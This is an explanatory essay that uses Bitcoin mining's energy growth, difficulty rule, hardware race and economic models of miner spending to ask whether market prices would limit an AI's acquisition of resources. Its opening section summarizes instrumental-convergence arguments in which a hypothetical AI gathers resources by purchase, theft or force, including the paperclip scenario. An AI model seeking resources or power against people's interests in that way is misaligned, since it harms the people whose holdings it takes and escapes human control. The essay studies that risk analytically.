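# What cryptocurrency mining's energy growth shows about market limits on resource acquisition

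## The question, and why mining is used to test it

Cryptocurrency miners use computers to check transactions and add them to a shared digital ledger, in return for payment in the ledger's own coins. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is the largest cryptocurrency and the one with the best data. As of June 2024, its miners were using electricity at a rate of about 138 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, roughly 0.54% of the world's consumption, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025). That total is the sum of decisions by many separate operators, and no government or company set it. Each operator expected to earn more from a machine than the machine and its power would cost.

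Mining is a useful case for testing an argument about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to gather energy, computing power and materials as a means to almost any goal. A common reply is that these resources cost money, and that their price rises as one buyer takes more. Miners use electricity to win a prize in open competition, and the record now covers almost eighteen years, so it gives some evidence on what competition does and doesn't limit.

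### The worry and the market reply

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because they would develop certain "drives" unless their designers took care to counteract them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro illustrated it with a chess-playing robot in a conference talk on the paper, later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). More computing power would help the robot win, so it has a reason to get more, and a goal that mentions only chess gives no weight to the computers' current owners. Space, time, free energy and matter are similarly useful for nearly every goal.

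The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the name it now carries, instrumental convergence. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. Bostrom's thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. (Philosophers dispute how strong this convergence is; Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests it with decision theory.)

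Resources are on Bostrom's list for two reasons. With good enough technology, an agent could put generic matter and energy to almost any use, including faster computation, backup copies and defences. Getting more would also become easier as the technology matured. Once someone can build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch could in time claim a large part of the universe, so even resources of slight value would be worth acquiring. A modest goal doesn't obviously prevent this. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could keep spending resources to verify the count, then to verify the verification, for as long as it had nothing better to do and the checking didn't use up anything that mattered to it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the better-known version, in which an AI that runs a paperclip factory converts the Earth,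 and then parts of the rest of the universe, into paperclips. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a recent book on AI risk, attributes the danger to indifference rather than malice.

The 32-paperclip example depends heavily on its condition about cost. In the same paper, Bostrom grants that agents without a cheap way to get resources may often find the investment not worth making, and that the presence of other agents of similar power complicates the picture in ways nobody fully understands.

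The market reply starts from those two concessions. Suppose an agent has to buy its electricity. The first megawatt-hours come from the cheapest plants with spare capacity. After that, the price rises because the agent has to pay for more expensive plants or outbid existing users, such as an aluminium smelter. The agent stops buying when the next unit costs more than it is worth to the agent, and competition from rivals makes this happen sooner. On this view, scarcity limits the agent's consumption by raising the price, so no one has to instruct the agent to be moderate. Omohundro's own account of rational agents includes a similar idea. Under the "resource balance principle" in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a rational system divides its resources among its parts until the last unit adds equally to its goal in each. A system that treated money the same way would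 stop buying power once the money would add more to its goal elsewhere.

But the reply assumes that the agent buys. Omohundro lists trade as one means of getting what others have, next to manipulation, theft, domination and murder. The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the case without purchase. Gans borrowed the idea of a "jungle" economy, where there is no voluntary exchange and a stronger agent simply takes whatever a weaker one holds. If the AI is stronger than every human and always gains from one more unit, it ends up with everything, and the proof is trivial. The more interesting version makes strength expensive. Rank people by strength *s* from 0 to 1, let *f(s)* be what a person of strength *s* owns, and let *c(y)* be the cost to the AI of reaching strength *y*. What the AI has left for paperclips is then

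$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y).$$

Gaining strength is worthwhile as long as *f(y)* exceeds *c′(y)*, meaning that the next victim owns more than it costs to become strong enough to rob them. If this holds all the way up the ranking, the AI takes everything, but if the cost of strength overtakes the gain earlier and stays above it, the AI stops partway. Rising costs can therefore stop an agent that takes resources by force, as well as one that buys them, but only if the cost of force rises quickly enough, which the model doesn't guarantee. (Gans is hopeful for a different reason, which is that the AI would have to build a specialised power-seeking AI to do the taking and would then face the same control problem that humans face.) Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes a related point about conflict, arguing that an AI that could plausibly beat humanity,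 but couldn't be confident of it, has less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate than one that is sure to win.

### How proof of work works

Bitcoin has no bank to decide which transactions count, so its designers made the right to update the ledger expensive to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes the procedure. A miner collects recent transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number (the nonce) and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns any data into a short string that looks random. The block is valid only if the string begins with enough zeros. Nobody knows how to work backwards from the zeros to a suitable nonce, so the miner changes the number and tries again. Everyone else can check a winning answer with a single calculation.

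In this system, called proof of work, the first miner to find a valid answer announces it, adds the block and collects the block reward, which is new coins plus the fees users attach to their transactions. The number of new coins started at 50 per block and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It has been 3.125 since April 2024. Fees currently add little to this. *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 品傳媒, gives an average of 0.0265 coins per block for one day in late November 2026, under 1% of the reward.

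Each guess has the same chance of winning, regardless of how many the machine has already made, so a miner's expected share of the blocks is its share of all the guesses. The key measure is therefore the hash rate, the number of guesses per second that a machine or the whole network makes. The network's hash rate averaged 1,033 EH/s over the week to 23 November 2026, where 1 EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

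When miners collectively make more guesses, they produce more coins only briefly. Every 2,016 blocks, the Bitcoin software resets the difficulty, the setting that fixes how many guesses a block takes on average, to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. At 144 blocks a day and 3.125 new coins per block, all miners together receive 450 new coins a day. A miner with 1% of the hash rate can expect 4.5 of them. If only this miner doubles its machines, its share rises to just under 2% and it can expect about 8.9 coins a day. If everyone doubles, blocks come too fast for a week or so, then the difficulty resets and the miner is back to 4.5 coins a day with twice the electricity bill.

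The reset of 27 November 2026, for example, raised the difficulty by 7.61% to 145.09 trillion because machines had come back online and blocks were arriving early (BTC Mining Markets, *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760*, 2026). At that difficulty, finding a block takes roughly 620 billion trillion guesses. The coins a given machine could expect to earn fell by 7.08% overnight, although its owner had changed nothing.

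Miners are therefore competing for a fixed number of coins, and using more electricity only changes how those coins are divided among them. The spending does make the ledger more secure for users. Anyone who wants to rewrite it has to make guesses faster than the honest miners, so a higher hash rate makes an attack more expensive. But it doesn't let users make more transactions per hour.

Calculating electricity use from the number of guesses requires the machines' efficiency, measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy for a trillion guesses. The Cambridge survey put the average at 28.2 J/TH in June 2024, and its other figures imply a hash rate of about 557 EH/s. Multiplying the two gives 15.7 gigawatts (GW). Over the 8,760 hours in a year, a steady load of 15.7 GW uses about 138 TWh, which is the survey's total. Hash rate is a poor stand-in for power use because machines twice as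 efficient could make twice as many guesses on the same electricity.

### In what sense mining is an optimizer

Nobody runs the whole Bitcoin mining industry. The 49 firms that answered the Cambridge survey had headquarters in 16 jurisdictions and machines in 23 countries, and they accounted for only about half of the hash rate. But the industry behaves as if someone were steadily minimising the cost of a guess. Miners began on ordinary processors, then moved to graphics cards, then to chips that users could reconfigure for mining, and from 2013 to chips that can only mine. They also moved towards cheap power, because electricity made up more than 80% of the surveyed firms' cash operating costs. The median firm paid $45 per megawatt-hour.

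Some of this comes from planning by individual firms, but much of it comes from selection. An operator with old machines or expensive power loses money and leaves, so those who remain have lower costs on average, whether through skill or luck. Omohundro made the general point in the 2008 talk that competitors have an incentive to find and exploit each other's mistakes, which pushes everyone towards more rational behaviour.

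In the year to June 2024, the energy per guess improved by 24%, but total electricity use still rose by 17%. Each miner has a reason to save energy on a guess, but not to reduce the network's total use, because making fewer guesses would give its rivals a better chance of winning.

Mining is an autonomous optimizing system only in this limited sense. People sign every power contract and order every machine. Of the miners surveyed, 57% reported at least high concern about long-run increases in energy prices, and 47% reported the same about hostile government action. The network itself, by contrast, has no goals and no model of the world, and the difficulty rule is a calculation on the timing of past blocks. The claim that nobody directs the whole system also needs qualifying, because three manufacturers supply over 99% of the specialised machines, and Bitmain alone supplies 82%.

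Mining's record can test whether markets limit resource acquisition, but not whether a capable AI would seek resources, since the miners were people who wanted money. The conditions favor the market because miners mostly buy what they use and answer to the law, and the prize they compete for doesn't grow when they take more. If market limits failed under these conditions, they would be hard to rely on for an agent that faced none of them. If they held, we still wouldn't know whether they would hold in Gans's jungle.

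### Three meanings of a limit

Whether the market limits mining depends on whether "limit" refers to the money miners spend, the amount of electricity they use, or the harm they do to other people. Advocates and critics of mining can easily argue about different limits without noticing, because evidence for a limit on spending sounds like evidence for the other two.

A limit on spending means that miners as a group cannot spend more than their rewards are worth for long. Economists derived this limit from the assumption that anyone who expects a profit can start mining. If miners' costs fell as well as rose with their revenue, because they switched off machines when the coin's price dropped, that would support the limit. A bad quarter proves little either way, since miners buy hardware based on the prices they expect over several years, and they can be wrong. Years of losses across the whole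 group, while new investors kept paying for expansion, would be evidence against the limit.

A cap on miners' spending does not cap their energy use. At about $59,200 a coin, the price on 29 November 2026, the 450 coins issued each day were worth some $27 million. If miners had spent all of that on electricity at the Cambridge survey's median of $45 per MWh, they could have bought about 216 TWh a year. With power at half the price, or the coin at double, they could have bought 432 TWh. The Bitcoin software fixes neither price. The market reply therefore implies a limit on physical quantity only if miners' own buying makes power too expensive for them to continue. Electricity use that levelled off for that reason, while the coin's price held up or rose, would support this claim. The claim fails if use instead follows the coin's price upwards year after year as miners keep finding new sources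 of cheap power. A drop in electricity use after a crash in the coin's price supports only the limit on spending, because the miners had less money. Anyone can read the rewards off the ledger, but no meter covers the whole network, so the energy figures are estimates based on a hash rate inferred from the timing of blocks and on assumptions or surveys about the machines.

Harm to others is even less tied to a miner's budget. Such harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is therefore missing from its price. Cambridge attributes 39.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year to Bitcoin mining, about 0.08% of the global total, and miners don't pay for these emissions unless a government charges them. Mining can also raise or lower local electricity rates. The Congressional Research Service notes that a utility that builds a plant or upgrades its lines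 to serve miners might raise rates to recover the money, while one with spare capacity might use the extra sales to cut them. Harm needn't be proportional to the size of the industry, since a modest mine on a small grid can affect its neighbours more than a large one on a grid with spare capacity. There would be evidence of a market limit on harm if the damage shrank as miners' own costs rose, or if what they paid for power compensated the people around them. It would be evidence against one if bills or emissions rose around mines that were comfortably within their budgets, and fell only after a government stepped in.

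## 2009 to 2013: the difficulty rule and the first hardware race

Bitcoin's one built-in regulator, the difficulty rule, was designed to prevent inflation, without regard to electricity use. Whoever invented Bitcoin used the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto and announced the design on a cryptography mailing list in October 2008. A reader, Ray Dillinger, objected that computers get about 35% faster every year, so the supply of coins would grow at that rate too. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, answered that the difficulty would rise in proportion to total computing power and "keep the total new production constant". Many early users believed the rule would also keep the whole system in balance.

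### The rule, step by step

A block's hash, read as a number, has to fall below a target. Difficulty is the largest target the software allows divided by the current target, so a guess at difficulty 2 is half as likely to succeed as one at difficulty 1. According to O'Dwyer and Malone (2014) in *Bitcoin Mining and its Energy Footprint*, a block at difficulty *D* takes about *D* × 2³² guesses on average, or 4.3 billion times *D*.

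After every 2,016 blocks, each copy of the Bitcoin software makes the same calculation:

$$D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{old}} \times \frac{20{,}160}{t}$$

Here *t* is the number of minutes the last 2,016 blocks took, and 20,160 is the number of minutes in two weeks. If the fraction is above 4, the software uses 4, and if it is below ¼, the software uses ¼. The difficulty can't go below 1. A miner can't cheat by setting an easier target, because everyone else's software would reject the block.

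Nakamoto, posting as "satoshi", worked through a real case in the forum thread *Proof-of-work difficulty increasing* (2010). In February 2010, a set of 2,016 blocks took 9.4 days instead of 14. Dividing 14 by 9.4 gives 1.49, so the difficulty rose by that factor, from 2.53 to 3.78.

Suppose a network of identical machines draws 10 megawatts and finds a block every ten minutes, at the original reward of 50 coins. It produces 7,200 coins a day from 240 MWh, or 33 kWh per coin. If the owners double the number of machines, the network draws 20 megawatts and finds a block every five minutes. The next 2,016 blocks then take 10,080 minutes, or one week, during which the miners get twice as many coins a day. After that week, the software multiplies the difficulty by 20,160/10,080, which is 2, and blocks go back to ten minutes apart. The network now uses 480 MWh a day to produce the same 7,200 coins,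 or 67 kWh per coin. The fast week released coins earlier but did not add to the eventual total, because the halving schedule counts blocks rather than days.

The same arithmetic works in reverse. If half the machines leave, blocks come every twenty minutes, the 2,016 blocks take four weeks, and then the difficulty halves. The network is back to 10 megawatts and 33 kWh per coin. But falls take longer to correct than rises, because the software waits for a number of blocks and they are now arriving slowly. After a sudden tenfold rise in hash rate, the difficulty would catch up in about a week, over two resets. After a tenfold fall it would need 25 weeks. (The network went through a steep fall in 2021, after China banned mining.)

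Bitcoin had reached both limits of the difficulty rule by July 2010. Through most of 2009 there were too few miners to find a block every ten minutes, even at the minimum difficulty. The Bitcoin Wiki's *2009* counts 32,490 blocks for the year, when a full year at the target rate would have produced 52,560. The difficulty first rose on 30 December, by 18%. In July 2010, after a rush of new users, miners finished a set of 2,016 blocks in about three and a half days, and the software raised the difficulty by the maximum factor of four, from 45.38 to 181.54. By the end of August it was 623, having fallen only once that year, by 8% in May.

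So the rule held the rate of output steady, as intended, but it puts no limit on input. The formula uses only the old difficulty and the time the blocks took, so it gives the same result whether the guesses took a village's worth of electricity or a country's. In an August 2010 forum thread, *Bitcoin minting is thermodynamically perverse*, a user called gridecon pointed out that one netbook could generate all the coins and they would enter circulation at the same rate. *Bitcoins: Made in China* (2014) explains in economic terms that because the number of blocks is fixed, the resources that go into them vary with the profit miners expect.

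Higher difficulty does affect miners' decisions, because it cuts the coins each machine earns. But whether an owner then switches a machine off depends on the price of the coin and the price of power, and neither is in the formula. (Economists later proved that raising the difficulty doesn't reduce the total resources miners use.)

### From ordinary processors to single-purpose chips

Miners went through four kinds of hardware in the first five years. *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) traces this sequence, which happened mostly because mining is such simple work. Each guess runs the same short calculation, and no guess depends on the result of another. An ordinary processor has a lot of circuitry for less regular tasks, and this circuitry uses power without contributing to mining.

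Graphics cards suit the job better because they do many simple calculations in parallel. Next came reconfigurable chips called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). Miners laid out the 64 rounds of the hash function one after another on the chip, like stations on an assembly line, so that it finished a guess every clock cycle. The mining-only chips that replaced FPGAs, called application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), have a similar layout fixed in silicon.

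In the table below, the figures for the processor and the first graphics card come from O'Dwyer and Malone, and the rest come from Taylor. The last column is calculated from the speed and power draw. Sizes in nanometres (nm) refer to the manufacturing process, and chips with smaller sizes are generally more efficient.

| Hardware | In use for mining from | Example | Guesses per second | Joules per terahash |
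|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | January 2009 | Intel Core i7 950 | 18.9 million | 7,900,000 |
| Graphics card | 2010 | ATI 5770 | 214.5 million | 500,000 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | Board with four Spartan-6 chips | 860 million | 45,000 |
| ASIC, 110 nm | January 2013 | Avalon | 66 billion | 9,100 |
| ASIC, 55 nm | Mid-2013 | BitFury (one chip) | 2.5 billion | 800 |

The energy per guess therefore fell almost ten-thousandfold in under five years. Lasi and Saul (2020), in *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin*, use rounder figures for each era and get a roughly five-thousandfold improvement between the first processors and the chips of mid-2013, so the choice of machines doesn't much affect the order of magnitude.

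More efficient hardware did not reduce total electricity use, because the number of guesses grew far more than efficiency did. At a difficulty of 1, the whole network made about 7 million guesses a second, which a single Core i7 could have managed. By mid-March 2014 the difficulty was 4.25 billion. Even if every miner had the best chip, which used a ten-thousandth of the energy per guess, four billion times as many guesses would take about 400,000 times as much electricity. The coin's price also rose from $0.08 in July 2010 to a peak of $1,242 in November 2013, so miners had much more money to compete for.

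Some of this growth ran into physical limits, but miners mostly found ways around them. Taylor describes graphics-card miners hanging five cards over one cheap motherboard. Each card drew about 300 watts, so larger collections soon needed more power than a home connection could supply. The successful operators moved to warehouses, which had cheap industrial electricity and room for cooling.

### Why one upgrade forced the next

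In an early forum reply, *Re: A few suggestions*, Nakamoto pointed out that if everyone bought faster machines, they would get no more coins than before. Nakamoto proposed a "gentleman's agreement" to put off using graphics cards for as long as possible, so that newcomers could keep competing with ordinary computers.

The agreement to hold off on mining with graphics cards didn't last. In May 2010 the programmer Laszlo Hanyecz announced a way to do it. Hanyecz later recalled that Nakamoto wrote privately that clusters of graphics cards would inevitably "hog all the generated coins", but that there was no need to hasten the day (Bitcoin Institute, *Laszlo Hanyecz recalls Satoshi's pushback on premature GPU mining (May 2010)*). By October anyone could download software for mining with graphics cards. The agreement had little chance of holding, since whoever broke it first would gain the most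 and nobody could stop them.

In a simple example, ten miners with equal machines share 7,200 coins a day, so each gets 720. Each spends the equivalent of 400 coins on electricity and keeps 320. Then one of them buys machines that make five times as many guesses on the same electricity. Once the difficulty resets, the upgraded miner gets 5/14 of the coins, about 2,571 a day. The other nine get about 514 each, and each one's profit drops to 114, although they have changed nothing.

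When a second miner upgrades, the remaining eight get 400 coins each and only break even. After a third upgrade, the other seven get 327 each and lose money every day they keep mining. They can buy the new machines or leave. If all of them buy, each miner again gets 720 coins and has the same electricity bill as at the start, but has also paid for the new hardware. The network uses as much energy as before, even though each guess takes 80% less. Any miner that used the new machines to cut its electricity bill by 80%, instead of making five times as many guesses, would have been left with about a fifth of its former share.

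Lasla, Alsahan and colleagues (2020) blame the difficulty rule for pushing miners to invest in more powerful machines in *Green-PoW*, their proposal for a less wasteful system. They are partly right, because the rule fixes the total output, so one miner's extra coins have to come from the others. But the difficulty would stay the same if nobody upgraded or expanded, so the pressure comes from competitors' investment, and the rule spreads it to all miners.

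The real race was harsher than the example because it never paused long enough for everyone to catch up. Taylor calculates that the difficulty grew by an average of 13.7% every two weeks over Bitcoin's history to 2017. At that rate, a machine earns more than half of its lifetime coins in its first three months, so getting a machine early was worth much more than getting it at a low price.

Butterfly Labs, a Kansas company, took orders for ASIC machines in June 2012 and planned to ship in November, but the chips used four to eight times more power than expected, and the company needed nearly a year to clear its backlog. Avalon, a company in Shenzhen, delivered first. On 30 January 2013 its first customer, the Bitcoin developer Jeff Garzik, received a machine priced at 108 coins and earned about 15 coins with it on the first day. At that rate it would have paid for itself in a little over a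 week. *Bitcoin grows up, gets its own hardware*, a post from the time by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, estimated that about 300 Avalon machines, which would cost under $400,000 at $1,299 each, would have more computing power than the entire existing network.

Older machines could not compete with numbers like these. In July 2013 an account manager at Butterfly Labs told CoinDesk, for *Inside Butterfly Labs*, that miners with graphics cards were dropping out because electricity cost too much for what they earned. CoinDesk concluded that FPGA machines couldn't survive the arrival of ASICs either. Butterfly Labs staff compared the race to a "treadmill". Some chip makers also fell behind. Two American companies, HashFast and CoinTerra, released 28 nm machines in late 2013 or soon after, but BitFury had already deployed huge numbers of its more efficient 55 nm chips. Both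 American companies went out of business.

The supply of hardware may have slowed growth in these years more than the cost of power did. Lasi and Saul modelled miners who add machines whenever the day's revenue exceeds the day's electricity bill. To match the actual hash rate up to 2019, they had to assume a delay of about four years in adding machines, which they attributed to a chronic shortage. This is weak evidence for 2009 to 2013, because the model fits badly before the ASIC era and uses an electricity price that was surely too low for people mining at home. But it is consistent with the backlogs. If the shortage explanation is right, mining in this period was still well short of any limit that electricity prices would have set.

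### The comparison with Ireland

In June 2014, O'Dwyer and Malone, of the Hamilton Institute at Maynooth, presented one of the first academic estimates of mining's electricity use. They reported that it was comparable to Ireland's, and people kept using the comparison.

O'Dwyer and Malone calculated the network's hash rate from the difficulty. At one block every ten minutes, miners must be making *D* × 2³² guesses every 600 seconds, which was about 30,400 trillion guesses a second in mid-March 2014. Multiplying that rate by the energy used per guess gives the power. Nobody knew which machines people were running, so they calculated the power for two extreme cases. If everyone had good graphics cards, the average would be 500,000 J/TH, and if everyone had the best specialised hardware, it would be 500 J/TH. They expected the truth to be in between and settled on a range of 0.1 to 10 gigawatts.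 Ireland used about 3 gigawatts on average, which is inside the range, so they called the comparison plausible.

A range that wide would also have fitted many other countries, and the paper's own figures are evidence against the upper part of it. Mining could have used 3 gigawatts only if the average machine needed about 100,000 J/TH, making it less efficient than the FPGA boards of 2011. But O'Dwyer and Malone found that graphics cards and FPGAs had been losing money since mid-2013, even at 10 cents per kWh, a low price for Europe. At that price, 3 gigawatts would have cost $7.2 million a day, while miners were receiving 3,600 new coins a day, worth about €1.4 million.

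Botnet operators and enthusiasts don't always consider the cost of electricity, but they are unlikely to account for a gap like that. If most of the guesses came from ASICs, as the economics suggest, the network drew between 24 megawatts (if all the chips were BitFury's) and 280 megawatts (if all were Avalon's). Even the higher figure is less than a tenth of Ireland's consumption.

The comparison later came true. A BBC article, *Bitcoin: Does it really use more electricity than Ireland?*, cited an estimate of 32.56 TWh a year for Bitcoin, compared with 25.07 TWh for Ireland in 2015. Better hardware had slowed the growth in electricity use but not stopped it. Malone told DW that the best machines became about five times as efficient between 2014 and the start of 2017, while the hash rate rose nearly sevenfold. The hash rate then rose about sixfold during 2017, with no comparable improvement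 in the machines.

### What people thought the rule would balance

Users in 2010 were impressed by how the difficulty adjusted to a sudden rush of new machines. After the July jump, a forum member called knightmb was "astounded by how much thought was put into this system to keep it balanced". A month later, when gridecon complained about the energy, knightmb replied that anyone who rented thousands of computers to mine would soon stop making money, because the system would adjust to offset them. Another member, pyrrhos, called the system self-regulated because people would switch off their machines if a coin cost more to make than it was worth. At least one participant had already cut back from four processor cores to one.

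These replies conflate several kinds of balance. The rule balances the timing of blocks well. The balance between the cost of mining and the value of the coins depends on the miners, who join when there is a profit and leave when there isn't. Nakamoto explained in a post of 21 February 2010, reprinted in *From the archive (21 Feb 2010)*, that when the price is above cost, people generate more, the difficulty rises, and the cost moves up towards the price. This implies that if the price rises a thousandfold, spending on mining will follow.

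Nakamoto also defended the electricity use, comparing mining to gold mining, which is wasteful but makes a useful medium of exchange available, and predicting that Bitcoin's usefulness would far exceed its electricity cost. That may be true, but the difficulty rule doesn't ensure it, because miners' spending depends on the value of the reward, not on how many transactions people make. Gridecon, who came to support Bitcoin during the discussion, raised another problem that no one really answered. Someone who controls a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, mines with electricity that other people pay for. Falling profits won't drive that miner out, and may leave them with a larger share of the mining.

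Nakamoto briefly considered a direct limit on input. The network could run the contest for only one minute in every ten, and miners could idle for the other nine. But a computer joining later could not have checked that earlier miners had stopped for those nine minutes.

Even a workable version might have saved less than it appears to. In January 2009, the same mailing list had discussed the energy use of proof-of-work tokens in general, after John Gilmore objected to any system "designed to burn all available cycles". Leichter (2009), in *Re: Proof of Work -> atmospheric carbon*, replied that a digital coin has value only because it costs something real to make. Without the cost of power, the expense would be the computer itself. Miners who could run their machines for only one minute in ten would have had good reason to spend the savings on more machines.

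## 2014 to 2018: economists derive a ceiling on spending

Nakamoto remarked on a forum in 2010 that mining costs move up towards the price of a coin. By 2018 economists had derived this claim from explicit assumptions and compared it with several years of data. According to their result, miners as a group can spend no more than the value of the rewards they receive. The result does not establish how much electricity that money buys or what determines the value of the rewards.

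### Free entry and zero profit

The University of Chicago economist Eric Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, gives a short derivation. Let *N* be the number of units of computing power in the network, *c* the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to find a block, and *P* the value of the block reward. Each unit has a 1/*N* chance of winning, so its owner can expect to earn *P*/*N* per block. If that is more than *c*, it pays to add another unit, and nobody can stop a newcomer from doing so. Every extra unit lowers the chances of all the others. Entry therefore continues until

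$$N \times c = P.$$

Suppose the reward for each block is worth $200,000 and a unit of computing power costs 20 cents per block to run. With 800,000 units in the network, each earns 25 cents on average, and the 5 cents of profit attracts more units. At a million units the profit is gone. At 1.2 million each earns less than 17 cents, which doesn't cover its cost, so some owners leave.

The cost *c* covers hardware as well as electricity. Budish writes it as *rC* + *e*, where *C* is the price of a machine, *r* is the cost of tying up that money for the length of a block (including the machine's loss of value), and *e* is the cost of electricity. Because *r* includes a normal return for the risk, miners who make "zero profit" still earn what they could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

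Budish credits earlier papers with versions of this condition, the oldest from 2013. Economists knew the pattern from other contests in which people spend resources to win an existing prize and the spending tends to use up the prize's value. Budish's example is the race among high-frequency traders for ever faster connections.

The equation overstates total spending when some miners have lower costs than others. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024), a longer version of the paper, points out that only the last unit to enter has to break even. If half of the million units cost 12 cents because their owners have cheap power, and the other half cost 20 cents, miners spend $160,000 of the $200,000 and the owners with cheap power keep the rest. So *P* is the most miners can spend without a loss, and they may spend less.

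### What happens with few miners

The derivation assumes that no single miner is large enough to affect the odds. Nicola Dimitri (2017), in *Bitcoin Mining as a Contest*, worked out what happens when miners are large. If a miner has *h* units out of a total of *H*, its chance of winning is *h*/*H*. It keeps adding units until one more brings in only as much as it costs:

$$\frac{P\,(H-h)}{H^2} = c.$$

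The term *H* − *h* is the computing power of the miner's rivals. It appears because a miner can only gain chances at its rivals' expense. Someone who already owns half the network gets little from a new machine, since half of the chances it wins would have gone to the same owner's other machines. For *n* equal miners, *h* is *H*/*n*, and total spending comes to

$$cH = \frac{n-1}{n}\,P.$$

Two miners therefore spend half the reward between them. With a $200,000 reward, each spends $50,000 and expects to win $100,000. If one raised its spending to $60,000, its chance of winning would rise to 54.5%. That would add about $9,100 to its expected winnings, less than the extra $10,000 it spent. Five miners together spend 80% of the reward, and twenty spend 95%. A lone miner would spend almost nothing, because it wins every block however few machines it runs.

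This complicates the market reply, in which competition makes an agent stop buying sooner. Each miner does spend less when it has more rivals. One of two miners spends $50,000 per block, and one of twenty spends $9,500. But the twenty together spend $190,000, almost twice the $100,000 that the two spend together. In an ordinary market, more competition usually brings buyers more goods or lower prices. Here the number of coins stays the same, so more competition only raises total spending.

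Miners waste the most when their costs are equal. Dimitri gives an example in which three miners' costs per unit of computing power are in the ratio 3:4:5, and by Dimitri's formulas they spend 61% of the reward. If the cheapest miner then cuts its cost from 3 to 0.5, the most expensive one drops out. The network's computing power rises by a third, but spending falls to 20% of the reward, because the remaining rival has little chance of winning and the leader doesn't need to spend much to stay ahead. Something similar may have happened for a few weeks in early 2013, when the first owners of Avalon machines had a huge advantage. The advantage didn't last, because other people could buy the same machines.

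### Why difficulty doesn't restrain miners

Joshua Gans, who modelled AI in a "jungle" economy, also worked on mining. Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, asked whether the difficulty setting could hold down the use of resources, as some early users had hoped. They treated mining as a research race, in which each miner chooses how much computing technology to buy and the first to complete a certain number of calculations (the difficulty) wins. (Real mining is more like a lottery, but their main result needs only that identical miners have identical chances.)

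If the number of miners is fixed, raising the difficulty leads each to buy more technology. But if anyone can enter, the miners' total cost equals the reward, whatever the difficulty. Ma and colleagues conclude that free entry alone determines resource use for a given reward, and that difficulty only determines how long a block takes. However, if Bitcoin aimed for a block every five minutes instead of ten and still paid the same reward for each, miners would receive and spend twice as much per hour.

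They also consider a single miner that knows the difficulty will fall if it uses less computing power. That miner could let the difficulty drop to the minimum and run the whole network on a laptop. Running the network actually cost billions of dollars a year by then.

Ma and colleagues suggest saving resources by admitting only a limited number of miners. Dimitri's formula makes this look less promising, because even five equal miners would spend 80% of the reward. To save most of the reward, a network would need one miner or a few that didn't compete, and its users would have to trust them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled the benefits of competition, so their result shows how much spending open entry causes, but not whether the benefits justify it.

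### When hardware can't be resold

In all these models, miners can adjust their computing power freely. In practice, a mining chip has no other use, and its owner can't get the money back if the coin's price collapses. Prat and Walter (2018), in *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, built this constraint into a model they could compare with data.

Prat and Walter's key quantity is revenue per unit of hash rate. If it rises far enough, people buy machines, which raises the difficulty and stops revenue per unit from rising further. They call this upper limit a barrier. There is no matching lower limit, because the machines stay in the network when the coin's price falls. Anyone buying a machine therefore faces the full risk of a fall but gets only part of the gain from a rise, and won't buy until current revenue is high enough to make up for that. The barrier is higher for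 more volatile coins.

Miners wait to enter until entry breaks even. Prat and Walter point out that if a miner waited longer for better terms, rivals would buy machines first.

In the model, the hash rate on day *t* is

$$Q_t = \max\left(Q_{t-1},\ \frac{R_t}{B_t}\right),$$

where *R* is the total reward in dollars and *B* is the barrier, which comes down as hardware improves. Suppose miners receive $30 million a day and the barrier is $50,000 a day per EH/s. The hash rate will be 600 EH/s. If the coin's price doubles, people buy machines until it reaches 1,200 EH/s. If the price then falls back, the hash rate stays at 1,200 EH/s and each EH/s earns only $25,000. Nobody buys another machine until the price recovers or better hardware lowers the barrier to that level.

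Prat and Walter tested this on data from April 2011 to January 2013, when most miners used graphics cards, and from October 2014 to March 2017, when they used ASICs. They left out the months in between because hardware was improving too fast for the model's assumption of steady progress. For each period, they used the actual daily value of the reward and chose the barrier's starting height and rate of decline to match the hash rate as closely as possible. In the best fit, the price of computing power fell by more than two-thirds a year in the first period and by a little over half in the second.

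The simulated hash rate followed the real one closely over the long run. In the second period, the model still fit the later data well when Prat and Walter chose the two numbers using only the early data. The same test was inconclusive for the first period, because the hash rate had grown only at the beginning and end. The model did worse around the halving of July 2016, which its miners don't anticipate, and when the coin's price jumped by 30% or more in a day, since real miners had to wait for deliveries. It also couldn't reproduce any fall in the hash rate, because Prat and Walter assumed that nobody switches a machine off.

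This is fairly good evidence that miners respond to rewards as the theory predicts, because the model has few adjustable numbers. But the model makes forecasts only in a limited sense, since it needs the coin's future price as an input. Revenue per unit also mostly stayed below the barrier, which Prat and Walter find remarkable because they had fitted the barrier to the hash rate alone. This adds less evidence than they suggest, because revenue per unit is the reward divided by the hash rate, and a model that gets the hash rate right will get revenue per unit nearly right too.

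Their model also changes the meaning of the ceiling slightly. In it, miners break even on average over a machine's life, so they can earn well above their costs during a boom and well below them afterwards.
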